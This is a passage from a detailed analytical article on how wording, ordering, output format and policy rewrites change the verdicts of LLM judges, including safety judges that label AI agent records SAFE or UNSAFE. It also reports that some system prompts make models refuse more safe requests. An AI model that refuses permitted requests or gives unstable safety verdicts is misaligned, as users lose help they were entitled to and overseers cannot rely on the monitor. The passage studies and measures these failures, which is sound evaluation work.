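Li, Dou and colleagues advise developers to try less conventional prompts, such as letter grades or a list that starts with the best level. The evidence is stronger for starting with the best level, which raised 8 of the 10 correlations with human scores. Letter grades raised 5 and Roman numerals 4, about what chance would produce. Random order raised only 3.

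Like average agreement, a stable correlation can hide changes in individual verdicts. A rank correlation would not change even if the judge lowered every score by a point. The study charts how often each score occurred. These frequencies changed little for most judges but noticeably for Qwen3-8B. The study does not count how many answers received a different score.

Adding a reference answer with a score attached had a much stronger effect than renaming or reordering the levels. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores close to it. A reference answer with full marks did not have this effect and generally led to the closest match with human scores. Adding a reference answer changes the prompt's information rather than its format, but a developer who adds an example to illustrate the answer format may unintentionally suggest a score.

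### The order of criteria, categories and instructions

When one prompt asks for several scores, a criterion's place in the list can affect its score. In Padolsey's tests, the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last, a small difference of roughly 0.14 points for an average score of 4. Asking for the scores together or separately can matter more. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored clarity alone, and 4 out of 5 when it scored other criteria in the same answer. This is a single example, and the direction of the effect varied.

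Zhang and colleagues tested the same choice more systematically. They asked two judges about each criterion of a rubric in a separate call, then about all criteria in one call. The combined prompt is cheaper but was less accurate in seven of eight settings. With Qwen2.5-3B, a very small judge, it also produced more "true" verdicts at every position in the list, and the increase was smallest near the end. Moving a criterion within the rubric could therefore change whether the judge says an answer meets it. The effect was much weaker with gpt-oss-20b.

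These results apply to the many prompts that list accuracy, clarity and helpfulness together and require a score for each, but they don't apply directly to benchmarks like HealthBench, where the judge sees one criterion at a time.

For classification, Padolsey reports that models changed their answer on an ambiguous item nearly every time the prompt template or the order of the categories changed, and that some did so every time. Because the items were chosen for their ambiguity, this shows that flips are possible but not how common they are. Padolsey gives no separate figure for the order of the categories.

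It's also unclear whether the rubric should come before or after the text to be judged. Most language models process a prompt from left to right, so a rubric at the start can influence how the model represents the text, whereas a rubric at the end is closer to the verdict. Direct comparisons of the two positions with current judges are hard to find. Li, Dou and colleagues, for example, put the rubric after the text in every version of their prompt, so their results for reordered levels might not hold for a rubric that comes first. Weng and colleagues tested another kind of reordering with safety judges, moving an exception within a policy.

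### Reasons before or after the verdict

OpenAI's guide and the textbook quoted at the beginning disagree about whether a judge should give its verdict or its reasons first. The order matters because a model writes its answer one token at a time, so the verdict can depend on the written reasons, including any mistakes in them, only if the reasons come first. Otherwise, they can only justify a decision the model has already made.

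Some evidence supports the intuitive advice to have the judge reason before it gives a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges were less consistent when the prompt allowed only a verdict than when it required a detailed explanation first. On difficult comparisons, Qwen3-30B became much less stable without the explanation, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Yorke's results for GPT-4.1 also fit the advice, since the prompts without reasoning changed the most outcomes.

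Zhang and colleagues tested both removing the judge's explanation and moving it after the verdict. Judges that gave the verdict first and then explained it were the most accurate in five of eight settings. In seven of eight settings, their explanations also fitted the verdict better than those of judges that reasoned first. Models trained with the verdict-first judges' verdicts did best in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that reasons first may write a faulty explanation and then follow it.

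Putting the verdict first also made judges more lenient. They gave more correct "true" verdicts but fewer correct "false" ones. Changing the order can therefore change how readily a judge passes an answer, even when overall accuracy hardly changes.

They also count a judge as more robust if its verdict stays the same under conservative, neutral and permissive instructions. Judges that decided first did best on this measure in seven of eight settings. The measure needs a cautious reading because a permissive instruction is supposed to change some verdicts, and a judge that ignored it would get a perfect score.

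The two judges in this experiment were small, and gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. Such models can work through a problem before they write the visible answer, even if the prompt asks for the verdict first. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the reasoning effort of ten current models that checked answers to difficult questions against the correct ones. Switching from medium to low effort changed 2.0% of verdicts and shifted accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The order of reasons and verdict may therefore matter less for reasoning models, at least when the judge is given the correct answer. On the 47 items that divided the judges most, however, the effort setting changed 13.5% of verdicts.

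### JSON and unreadable answers

Suppose a program expects a JSON answer such as {"verdict": "ACCEPTABLE"}. The judge might add a sentence before the opening brace, leave out a quotation mark, use a label that isn't on the list, or reach its token limit before the closing brace. A person could still understand most of these answers, but a strict program would find no verdict.

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured how much this depends on wording. Eight small open models sorted 4,000 news items into four topics. For each item, a model had to return a JSON record with the topic, a short supporting quotation and a list of three key phrases. Each model ran four wordings of the prompt three times each.

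Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON for 98.6% of items with the original wording, but for only 31.2% with one of the rewordings. When Maiti and Chowdhury also searched the damaged records for a topic, it matched the topic chosen under the original wording 94.1% of the time, so the rewording had mostly affected the output format rather than the model's decisions. Five of the eight models had no comparable formatting failure under any wording.

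The rewordings may not have been quite equivalent. The original prompt and the rewording that worked well for Qwen2.5-7B both call the key phrases "a list", while the two rewordings that failed ask for three phrases without using the word "list". In the one failed record that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the model wrote the three phrases without the square brackets that JSON requires for a list. The missing word seems a likely cause of Qwen2.5-7B's failures, but it doesn't explain the results for Llama 3 8B, which failed under one wording with the word "list" and did well under one without it.

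Some setups avoid failures of this size. In the study by Gondara and colleagues, the judges only had to return a short verdict, and at least 99.8% of the answers were readable in every combination of judge and format. Asking for fewer fields is an easy way to avoid errors. Some providers also offer a mode that blocks any token that would break the required format, which makes the record readable but does not ensure that the verdict is correct.

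JSON can also change the judgment itself. Earlier experiments by Tam and others, summarized by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, found that strict formats tended to worsen open-ended reasoning but left classification unaffected or improved it. Judging can involve both. The order of the fields also matters, because it determines whether the judge gives its reasons before its verdict. The standard prompt of Zhang and colleagues puts the reasons first, asking for an "explanation" field and then a "criteria_met" field.

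### How dropping unreadable answers biases a result

Many evaluation programs drop judge outputs they cannot parse. *VoirDire* (2026), for example, discards ratings that are missing, unreadable or outside the permitted range. This doesn't bias an average if the failures are unrelated to the verdict. But a judge may write more when it rejects an answer, because it has faults to explain, and a longer text has more chances to break the format.

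Suppose a judge would accept 120 of 200 answers and reject 80, a pass rate of 60%. It breaks the format in 5% of the acceptances and 30% of the rejections, which leaves 114 readable acceptances and 56 readable rejections. The reported pass rate is 114 ÷ 170, or 67%. In general, if *p* is the true pass rate and *a* and *r* are the shares of acceptances and rejections that the program can read,

reported pass rate = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

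The reported rate is correct only if *a* equals *r* (or if every answer has the same verdict). If the developer rewords the format instruction and every answer becomes readable, the reported pass rate drops from 67% to 60%. The judge appears to have become stricter, although no verdict has changed.

Other ways of handling the failures also introduce errors. Counting the 30 unreadable answers as rejections gives a pass rate of 57%, and counting them as acceptances gives 72%. Asking the judge again recovers some verdicts, but if the second attempt uses a different prompt, the results mix verdicts from two prompts. Searching the damaged answer for a label, as Maiti and Chowdhury did, is often better, provided the program doesn't mistake a label the judge only mentions for its verdict.

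A new score scale or a reordered prompt can change how often the judge keeps to the required format, as well as how it judges. Readers can only tell these effects apart if the developer logs how the program parsed each of the judge's answers and what it did when parsing failed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) makes this point about judges that debate one another before they decide. Debate can change many decisions, but without those logs nobody can attribute the changes to the debate.

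## Can judges tell a reworded rubric from a changed one?

A judge that called every text SAFE regardless of the rubric would pass any test of rewording, because its verdicts would never change. A useful judge must also change its verdicts in the right direction when the standard changes. Under a looser rubric, some texts that failed before should now pass, and none that passed should now fail.

Weng and colleagues tested the same safety judges on both reworded and changed rubrics. The judges applied a six-rule policy to records of AI agents at work. The rules covered illegal activity, fraud, harmful instructions, user data, unethical requests and consequential actions the user had not verified.

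### Equivalent and altered policies

A language model rewrote the policy in several ways. The examples below start from a rule that the agent "must not share private information without verified authorization".

| Change | Example | Same standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | Yes |
| Synonyms | "is prohibited from disclosing" replaces "must not share" | Yes |
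| Exception first | "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable." A second sentence forbids all other sharing. | Yes |
| Irrelevant notes | The rule stays the same, with a version number and a log entry around it. | Yes |
| Weaker duty | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." | No |
| Safe conduct first | "The agent handles private information appropriately when it verifies authorization before sharing." A second sentence calls other sharing unsafe. | No |
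| Strict to lenient | Strict: sharing is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Lenient: it is unsafe if the user clearly did not authorize the recipient or if it causes significant harm. | No |

Three annotators applied the six-point check described earlier to the rewrites of syntax, synonyms and exceptions. The model rewrote any that failed until they passed.

The records came from two public benchmarks, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. People labelled each ASSEBench record twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous (here, borderline) if they differ. Only about a tenth of ASSEBench is borderline, so they picked 150 records of each kind.

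GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 records. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 were usable. These are small, cheap models of the kind developers use to process large volumes of text. Weng and colleagues later ran GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, on 200 records.

### Flips under equivalent policies

The table gives excess flip rates in percentage points, with repeat noise subtracted. The last column comes from a second policy with a different structure, which the four small judges applied to 150 records.

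| Judge | Syntax | Synonyms | Exception first | All three | Repeat noise | All three, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 6.3 | not tested |

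Weng and colleagues summarize these results as excess flips of up to 9.1%, the figure for DeepSeek when exceptions move to the front. Gemini's figure for changed syntax was higher, at 10.4%, but it fell to 2.1% when they collected the data again later, while DeepSeek's figure for exceptions was 9.5%. They note that providers may have updated the models in between.

Moving exceptions is therefore the best-supported cause of excess flips. On a third benchmark, ATBench, it was also the most disruptive equivalent rewrite for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, although the effects were only 4 to 5 points. But its equivalence is the easiest to dispute. In the example above, the version with the exception first begins with acceptable conduct, as the "safe conduct first" version does, and some judges may be reacting to the same shift of emphasis in both. The equivalence of syntax and synonym changes is harder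 to dispute, and only Gemini had an excess above 3.5 points for those changes under the first policy.

The ranking of judges depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four small judges under the first policy and the largest under the second, while Claude Haiku went from third to first. So a developer can't assume a judge that was steady under someone else's policy will be steady under their own.

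GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, which suggests that larger models handle rewording better, though one model can't establish that. It still changed about 5.5% of its verdicts under the equivalent rewrites because it was noisy to begin with. Wording affected Claude Haiku more, but it changed fewer of its verdicts, about 4.3%.

The irrelevant notes flipped between 2.5% of verdicts (Gemini) and 10.5% (GPT-5.4-mini). Subtracting each judge's repeat noise leaves 0 to 4 percentage points. However, 35 of the 43 flips went from SAFE to UNSAFE, so the notes probably had some effect. Weng and colleagues suggest that version numbers and audit stamps make a policy seem stricter.

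A flip under an equivalent policy can also correct a mistake. Weng and colleagues describe an agent that correctly refuses a clearly illegal request. The judge called the record UNSAFE in every run under the original policy, but SAFE when the reworded policy put the exception first. SAFE was presumably the right verdict, though the flip still shows that the judge is unstable.

### Negations and exceptions in rubric items

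In a related experiment, *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026), each of 12 rubric criteria for emotional-support conversations was written as a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a conditional ("if the client has not asked for advice, ...") and a rule with an exception. Six inexpensive judges applied them in English and in Korean.

With English rubrics, judges gave different verdicts to the plain and negated versions in 12.1% of cases, and to the conditional and exception versions in 11.0%. With Korean rubrics, the rates were 14.1% and 14.9%. These rates are weaker evidence than the figures for certified policies because they include repeat noise, and because Claude drafted all the wordings and no person checked them.

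One of the flips shows how a judge can get a rewritten rule wrong. The Korean rubric said, in translation, that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku correctly observed that the counselor had summarized, which satisfies the rule, but it applied the rule backwards and returned "violated". Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that Han and Kim ran for comparison, never changed its verdict between the plain and negated English versions of the short test cases. But it also reasoned before answering, which the other judges did little or not at all, so its size may not be the reason.

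### From a strict policy to a lenient one

When Weng and colleagues replaced the strict policy with the lenient one, the five judges each changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts on 200 ASSEBench records. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from UNSAFE to SAFE, as they should under a more lenient policy.

| Judge | All records | Clear records | Borderline records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
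| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | not reported | not reported |

This shows that the judges do not ignore the policy. It also contradicts a central claim of the study, that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". After subtracting repeat noise, the strict-to-lenient switch flipped at least four times as many of each judge's verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and about fifty times as many for GPT-5.4-mini.

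The claim fits subtler changes to the standard better. Weakening the duty from "must not" to "should avoid" produced an excess of 4.9 points for Claude Haiku and 6.1 for Gemini, close to their figures for equivalent rewrites (3.6 and 7.6). For DeepSeek the excess was −2.5. The number of flips alone therefore doesn't show which of these policies had changed in meaning. This is not entirely a failure of the judges, since the annotators often saw no change in these rewrites either, and a slightly weaker duty may alter the correct verdict on only a few records.

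Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one is an easy test of whether a judge's verdicts move in the right direction. The policies had different rules, but the strict one also included an instruction to return UNSAFE when in doubt, and the lenient one included an instruction to lean towards SAFE in borderline cases. A judge could pass the test by following that one instruction and largely ignoring the rest of the policy.

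The verdicts on clear records suggest that the judges became more lenient generally, instead of mainly where the difference between the strict and lenient standards matters. A record is clear if people gave it the same label under both standards, so switching from strict to lenient should change few verdicts on those records. Yet DeepSeek's verdicts flipped on 68% of clear records, close to the 78% for borderline records, and Claude Haiku's flip rates for the two groups barely differed. These flips are not necessarily errors, because ASSEBench's labellers used the benchmark's own standards, which differ from the policies of Weng and colleagues.

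### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into one number between 0 and 1, the Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4*E* + 0.3*W* + 0.3*C*)

*E* is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values counted as 0. *W* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go the wrong way. *C* is the share of all flips under rewritten policies that occur on clear records under an equivalent rewrite. Weng and colleagues call these flips unreasonable, because neither the record nor the policy gives the judge a reason to change its verdict. If the result is negative, the score is 0.

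GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70 ("Moderate") and GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.54 ("Fragile"). The table shows how many points each judge lost for each part.

| Part of the score | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Excess flips (*E*) | 5 × 0.4 × 0.011 = 0.022 | 0 |
| Wrong direction (*W*) | 5 × 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.012 | 0 |
| Flips on clear records (*C*) | 5 × 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.270 | 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.465 |
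| Score | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The larger judge was perfect on the first two parts but still got the lower score. All of its deduction comes from *C*, as does almost 90% of GPT-5.4-mini's.

*C*, unlike *E*, is not corrected for repeat noise. Suppose wording never affects a judge, but the judge occasionally gives a random verdict, equally often on every record and under every policy. Three of the five rewrites behind *C* are equivalent. If half of the records are clear, as in the sample for GPT-5.4-mini, *C* will be about 3/5 × 1/2, or 30%. If two-thirds are clear, as in the ASSEBench sample for the judges that saw 200 records, it will be about 3/5 × 2/3, or 40%. This judge would score 0.55 on the first sample and 0.40 on the second, even though wording has no effect on its verdicts.

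The actual values of *C*, 18% and 31%, are lower than these, so they are no evidence that wording affected either judge. For GPT-5.6-sol, the excess flip rate suggests that wording had no effect, and the "Fragile" rating mostly reflects where the judge's random flips happened to fall. Its flip rates also imply only about 46 flips on the ASSEBench records, so a share of 31% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and the score by about 0.2.

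The difference between the two samples may explain most of the gap between the judges. If two-thirds of GPT-5.4-mini's records were clear and its flip rates stayed the same, its *C* would rise to about 28% and its score would drop to about 0.55, almost the same as GPT-5.6-sol's. This estimate assumes that GPT-5.4-mini's flips on clear records were spread evenly over the five rewrites.

A share is also a poor measure of how often verdicts flip. A judge that flipped only two verdicts out of thousands, both on clear records under equivalent rewrites, would have a *C* of 100% and score 0. Nor does the score measure how strongly a judge responds to a changed standard. A judge that flipped one verdict in the strict-to-lenient test, in the right direction, and no others would score a perfect 1, even though it would behave almost exactly like a judge that ignores its policy.

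The factor of 5 exaggerates the differences between judges. Weng and colleagues chose it so that the worst result, for Gemini with every unreadable answer counted as a flip, came out near zero (0.03). They then describe an order-of-magnitude spread between judges, but without the factor the same results would be 0.94 for GPT-5.4-mini and about 0.81 for Gemini.

The excess flip rate on clear records alone is a better answer to the original question. It is 2.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini (readable answers only), and all four are statistically distinguishable from zero. So wording changes a few in every hundred verdicts that should be easy.

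Weng and colleagues also include the separate results in a "Judge Card", a short standard report to publish alongside a benchmark. The card records the judge's version, the test date, the policy, the temperature, the answer-parsing method, and the number of repeated runs and unreadable answers. It is more useful than the score because readers can check the part of the result they care about and whether the test matches their own setup.

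### Reversed medical criteria

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reach a much harsher conclusion about judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the medical benchmark HealthBench. They first trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the chatbot's answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%. This could simply mean that some criteria are harder to meet than others, so they also tested what happens when a criterion is turned into its opposite.

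One study took 1,000 conversations with answers from two chatbots, Gemma and Llama, and had an LLM judge check the same answers against a criterion and its opposite. An answer that meets one should fail the other, and vice versa, but the judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Mistral-7B, which is no stronger, wrote the reversed criteria. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but give no error rate, and reversing a criterion is easy to get wrong. The opposite of "recommends emergency care" could be "does not recommend emergency care" or "advises against emergency care". An answer that doesn't mention emergency care meets the first reversal, but it meets neither the second nor the original criterion. If Mistral wrote many reversals of the second kind, the judge would have been right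 to return "not met" for both the original and the reversal on such answers.

The results fit that pattern. For Gemma's answers, the judge returned "not met" under both versions in 82.4% of cases and "met" under both in only 0.8%. But an overly negative judge would produce the same pattern, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The verdicts that changed when the criterion was reversed are no evidence that the judge applied the new criterion, because about as many would differ if the two verdicts on each answer were unrelated. For Gemma's answers, the judge found the criterion met in 13.3% of cases under one version and 5.1% under the other. Unrelated verdicts with these rates would differ in 0.133 × 0.949 + 0.051 × 0.867 = 17.0% of cases, and the observed figure was 16.8%. For Llama's answers, the same calculation gives 32.7%, against an observed 32.2%.

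A second test suggests that the problem extends beyond rubrics. Mistral wrote one answer to meet each criterion and another to violate it, and the judge evaluated both under the unchanged criterion. It found the criterion met for 59% of the answers meant to meet it and for 40% of those meant to violate it. The judge may be poor at separating good answers from bad ones, or the test answers may be unreliable. Either way, the experiment can't show much about how judges handle a changed standard. It is a good reason not to use such a small judge for medical rubrics, but it is weak evidence about current judges.

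### How much a detailed rubric adds

Earlier work suggested that LLM judges may do almost as well without rubrics. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues gave models from 2023 and 2024 three versions of a judge prompt. The first asked only for a rating of a text's quality, the second named a criterion such as coherence, and the third added a definition of the criterion and a description of each score. They compared the models' scores with human ratings on 34 criteria across eight datasets.

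For GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge, the correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the general question, 0.468 with the name of the criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric. Naming the criterion in a single word or phrase produced nearly all of the gain. The full rubric raised the correlation for Llama 3 8B from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered it for Phi-3 Medium from 0.367 to 0.334.

The judges may have ignored the details, or the details may have added nothing because a model already applies a fairly conventional definition of "coherence". Results on criteria with less obvious meanings support the second explanation. Full rubrics helped most with how engaging a text is, and on one collection of stories they raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340. Either way, high agreement with people doesn't show that a judge follows its rubric. The safety judges also demonstrated this by doing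 about equally well with no definition at all. Testing whether a judge follows its rubric requires a rubric that calls for something the judge would not do anyway.

### Standards that contradict what the judge has learned

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of this kind in *Judging Against the Reference*. Judges often have to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with wrong ones, such as the name of a different person, and human annotators checked the material. Under the instructions, an answer that matched the wrong reference counted as correct and the true answer counted as incorrect.

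The table shows how accurately judges followed the reference on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would score 0% with a wrong reference, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%. Most of the errors came from rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. Judges such as GPT-4o therefore seem to have required an answer to be true as well as to match. (*Task Matters* (2025) noticed a similar tendency in GPT-4o in a small check of 50 examples.)

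The cause does seem to be a conflict between the reference and the judge's stored knowledge. When Lee and colleagues used a wrong reference that matched the judge's own answer, accuracy hardly changed. More explicit instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on SciQ only from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points.

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that all judges are vulnerable and that larger models are no better is more general than their results support. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the Qwen model trained to reason did far better than its counterpart. The random replacements were also often absurd, so a judge might reasonably treat them as mistakes in the data. With more plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 77.1%.

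Judges can also learn conventions about numbers, such as that 5 is better than 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant "excellent", then converted the scores back. GPT-5.4 gave 81.9% of a set of news summaries the same score under both scales, compared with 86.2% when the original prompt ran twice. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement fell from 90.1% to 65.2%. A judge that ignored the reversal would have matched only on summaries it gave a 3, so both judges mostly followed the new scale. The newer one did so with little loss of agreement.

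These findings partly explain why some judges respond strongly to a lenient policy while others barely respond to altered safety definitions. A judge can follow a lenient policy by keeping its usual definition of harm and tolerating more harm, whereas an altered definition can require it to label as safe something it has learned to label as unsafe. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a similar limit in reward models, which often adapt poorly to written principles that differ from the preferences in their training data.

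But contradiction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 accepted references that presumably contradicted what it had learned in training, and most of the safety judges followed the absurd rule about ball sports. Both standards were hard to miss, unlike one or two altered rules in a familiar policy. The lenient policy was also hard to miss, because every rule repeated the same message.

A developer who makes a policy more lenient can therefore expect most judges to return SAFE more often, though not necessarily on the right texts. Adding a single exception to a familiar rule is riskier, because a judge could keep rejecting the texts the exception should allow while its overall accuracy still looks fine.

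## Which verdicts flip, and why?

The simplest explanation for a flip is that the new wording makes the judge slightly stricter or more lenient. Suppose a judge scores how severe each text is and returns UNSAFE for any score above a cut-off. In this account, rewording the rubric moves the cut-off but doesn't change the scores.

### A cut-off that moves

Let severity follow a standard normal curve. With a cut-off at *t*, the share of UNSAFE verdicts is 1 − Φ(*t*), where Φ(*t*) is the share of texts below *t*. In both rows of this table, a rewording lowers the cut-off by 0.3.

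| Cut-off | UNSAFE before | UNSAFE after | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.0 to 0.7 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
| From 3.0 to 2.7 | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.2% |

The same shift flips about 40 times as many verdicts in the first row as in the second, because far more texts lie between 0.7 and 1.0 than between 2.7 and 3.0. A judge can therefore look steady on one collection of texts, or one category of harm, and unsteady on another, even if the wording affects it in the same way on both. Even a low flip rate can matter when measuring how often a chatbot produces a rare kind of harm, since the UNSAFE rate in the second row more than doubles.

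Under the model, all flips from one rewording go in the same direction and occur on texts close to the cut-off. Flips in both directions, or on texts far from the cut-off, would be evidence against the model if they were more frequent than repeat noise. The noise is consistent with the model if a text's position varies a little from run to run.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) offers some support for this view of noise. Between identical runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference between judges came from how many items ever flipped. On those items, verdicts flipped at similar rates for all the judges, between 34% and 40%. We would expect this pattern if noisier judges differed only in having a wider band of uncertain texts around their cut-off.

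### How well the model fits

Deliberate changes in strictness fit the model well. When Weng and colleagues switched from a strict to a lenient policy, almost all flips went towards SAFE. On a standard normal curve, the cut-off has to move by at least 0.8 standard deviations to flip Claude Haiku's 32% of verdicts, and by at least 2.1 to flip DeepSeek's 70.5%. A shift this large also flips verdicts on many texts that were far from the original cut-off, so the flips on clear records in that test don't contradict the model. By the same calculation, Claude Haiku's excess of 3.6 percentage points under equivalent rewrites needs a shift of only about 0.1.

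Smaller changes to a policy can also push verdicts in one direction, as the irrelevant notes did. Describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct pushed GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini towards SAFE, although only the result for GPT-5.4-mini (*p* = 0.003) would remain significant after correcting for testing four judges. The rewrite changed the policy's standard as well as its order.

The cut-off model explains flips from equivalent rewrites less well. The excess flip rates combine both directions, so we can't tell from them whether the cut-off moved. The flips also don't cluster on borderline records the way the model predicts. GPT-5.4-mini's excess was 2.7 points on clear ASSEBench records and 3.2 points on the whole sample. Half of the sample was clear, so the excess on borderline records must have been about 3.7 points, only slightly higher than on clear ones.

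The cut-off model could still hold if each judge has its own cut-off and the texts near it are not the ones that divide people. Weng and colleagues found that different judges flipped mostly different records. For every pair of judges, less than 20% of the records that at least one flipped were flipped by both. They conclude that the weakness lies in the particular judge model and not in the content. But low overlap is partly what chance would produce. Two judges that each flipped a random 20% of records would have an overlap of only 11%, and random variation between repeated runs lowers the overlap even when wording affects both judges alike.

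Yagubyan reports that pairwise comparisons support the model better. The second prompt changed a question's flip rate by 13.4 points on average and made verdicts less consistent mainly on questions that were already borderline. However, for a question with a true flip rate of 20%, two batches of 20 runs would differ by about 10 points by chance alone.

### A moved cut-off or a loss of discrimination

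Rewording can also make a judge worse at telling safe texts from unsafe ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates this from a change in strictness. It needs texts whose correct verdicts are known. Let *H* be the share of unsafe texts that the judge labels UNSAFE (hits) and *F* the share of safe texts that it labels UNSAFE (false alarms). Then

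*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, *d*′, is the distance between the average safe text and the average unsafe one, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower value means that the judge says UNSAFE more readily.

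In this invented example, a judge evaluates 100 unsafe and 100 safe texts under three wordings.

| Wording | Unsafe texts labelled UNSAFE | Safe texts labelled UNSAFE | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stricter | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Confusing | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

The stricter wording moves the cut-off and changes at least 24 verdicts, all of which can be changes to UNSAFE. The confusing wording changes at least 30, half in each direction. A developer who monitored only the number of UNSAFE verdicts would notice the stricter wording (124 instead of 100) but miss the confusing one, which leaves the total at 100 but cuts accuracy from 84% to 69%. If the judge returns scores, the developer can correct for a moved cut-off by choosing another, but changing the cut-off can't restore the judge's lost ability to tell safe from unsafe cases.

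*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied these measures to 13 models' refusals of user requests, not to judges. The study varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a request, across eight priorities such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. The average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusal, and it was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. Differences in *d*′ were smaller and less consistent.

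More explicit prompts had a similar effect. Adding concrete conditions and a rule for doubtful cases lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while *d*′ barely changed (from 2.36 to 2.41). A model with these average values would mainly become more cautious, refusing 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%.

These system prompts asked for different behavior, so much of the shift comes from the models following instructions. The results therefore don't establish that rewording a rubric also moves a judge's cut-off and leaves its discrimination intact. The three proprietary models were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests per condition. The refusal labels came from a small LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which rated every response under three equivalent wordings of its rubric. The average kappa between wordings was 0.747, so the measurements depend somewhat on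 the wording of the judge's rubric or on the judge's repeat noise, which this figure includes.

The closest evidence on judges comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), which examines what happens when a developer replaces a judge with a newer version. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. With an equivalent paraphrase of the prompt, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the scores of version 3.1 did not change. Wording can therefore affect how well a judge separates texts, at least when the judge already separates them poorly. Mistral Small 3.2 could still distinguish flawed proposals from sound ones, since it found more defects in the flawed ones when asked to list defects without giving a score.

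Zhang and Yang's account of a judge also explains how verdicts can flip in both directions without noise. They treat a score as a weighted sum of the judge's assessments on several criteria, so a new version can change the weights as well as the overall strictness. Rewording a rubric could do the same. Suppose a judge rates the severity and likelihood of harm from 0 to 1 and returns UNSAFE if the weighted sum exceeds 0.6.

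| Text | Severity | Likelihood | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
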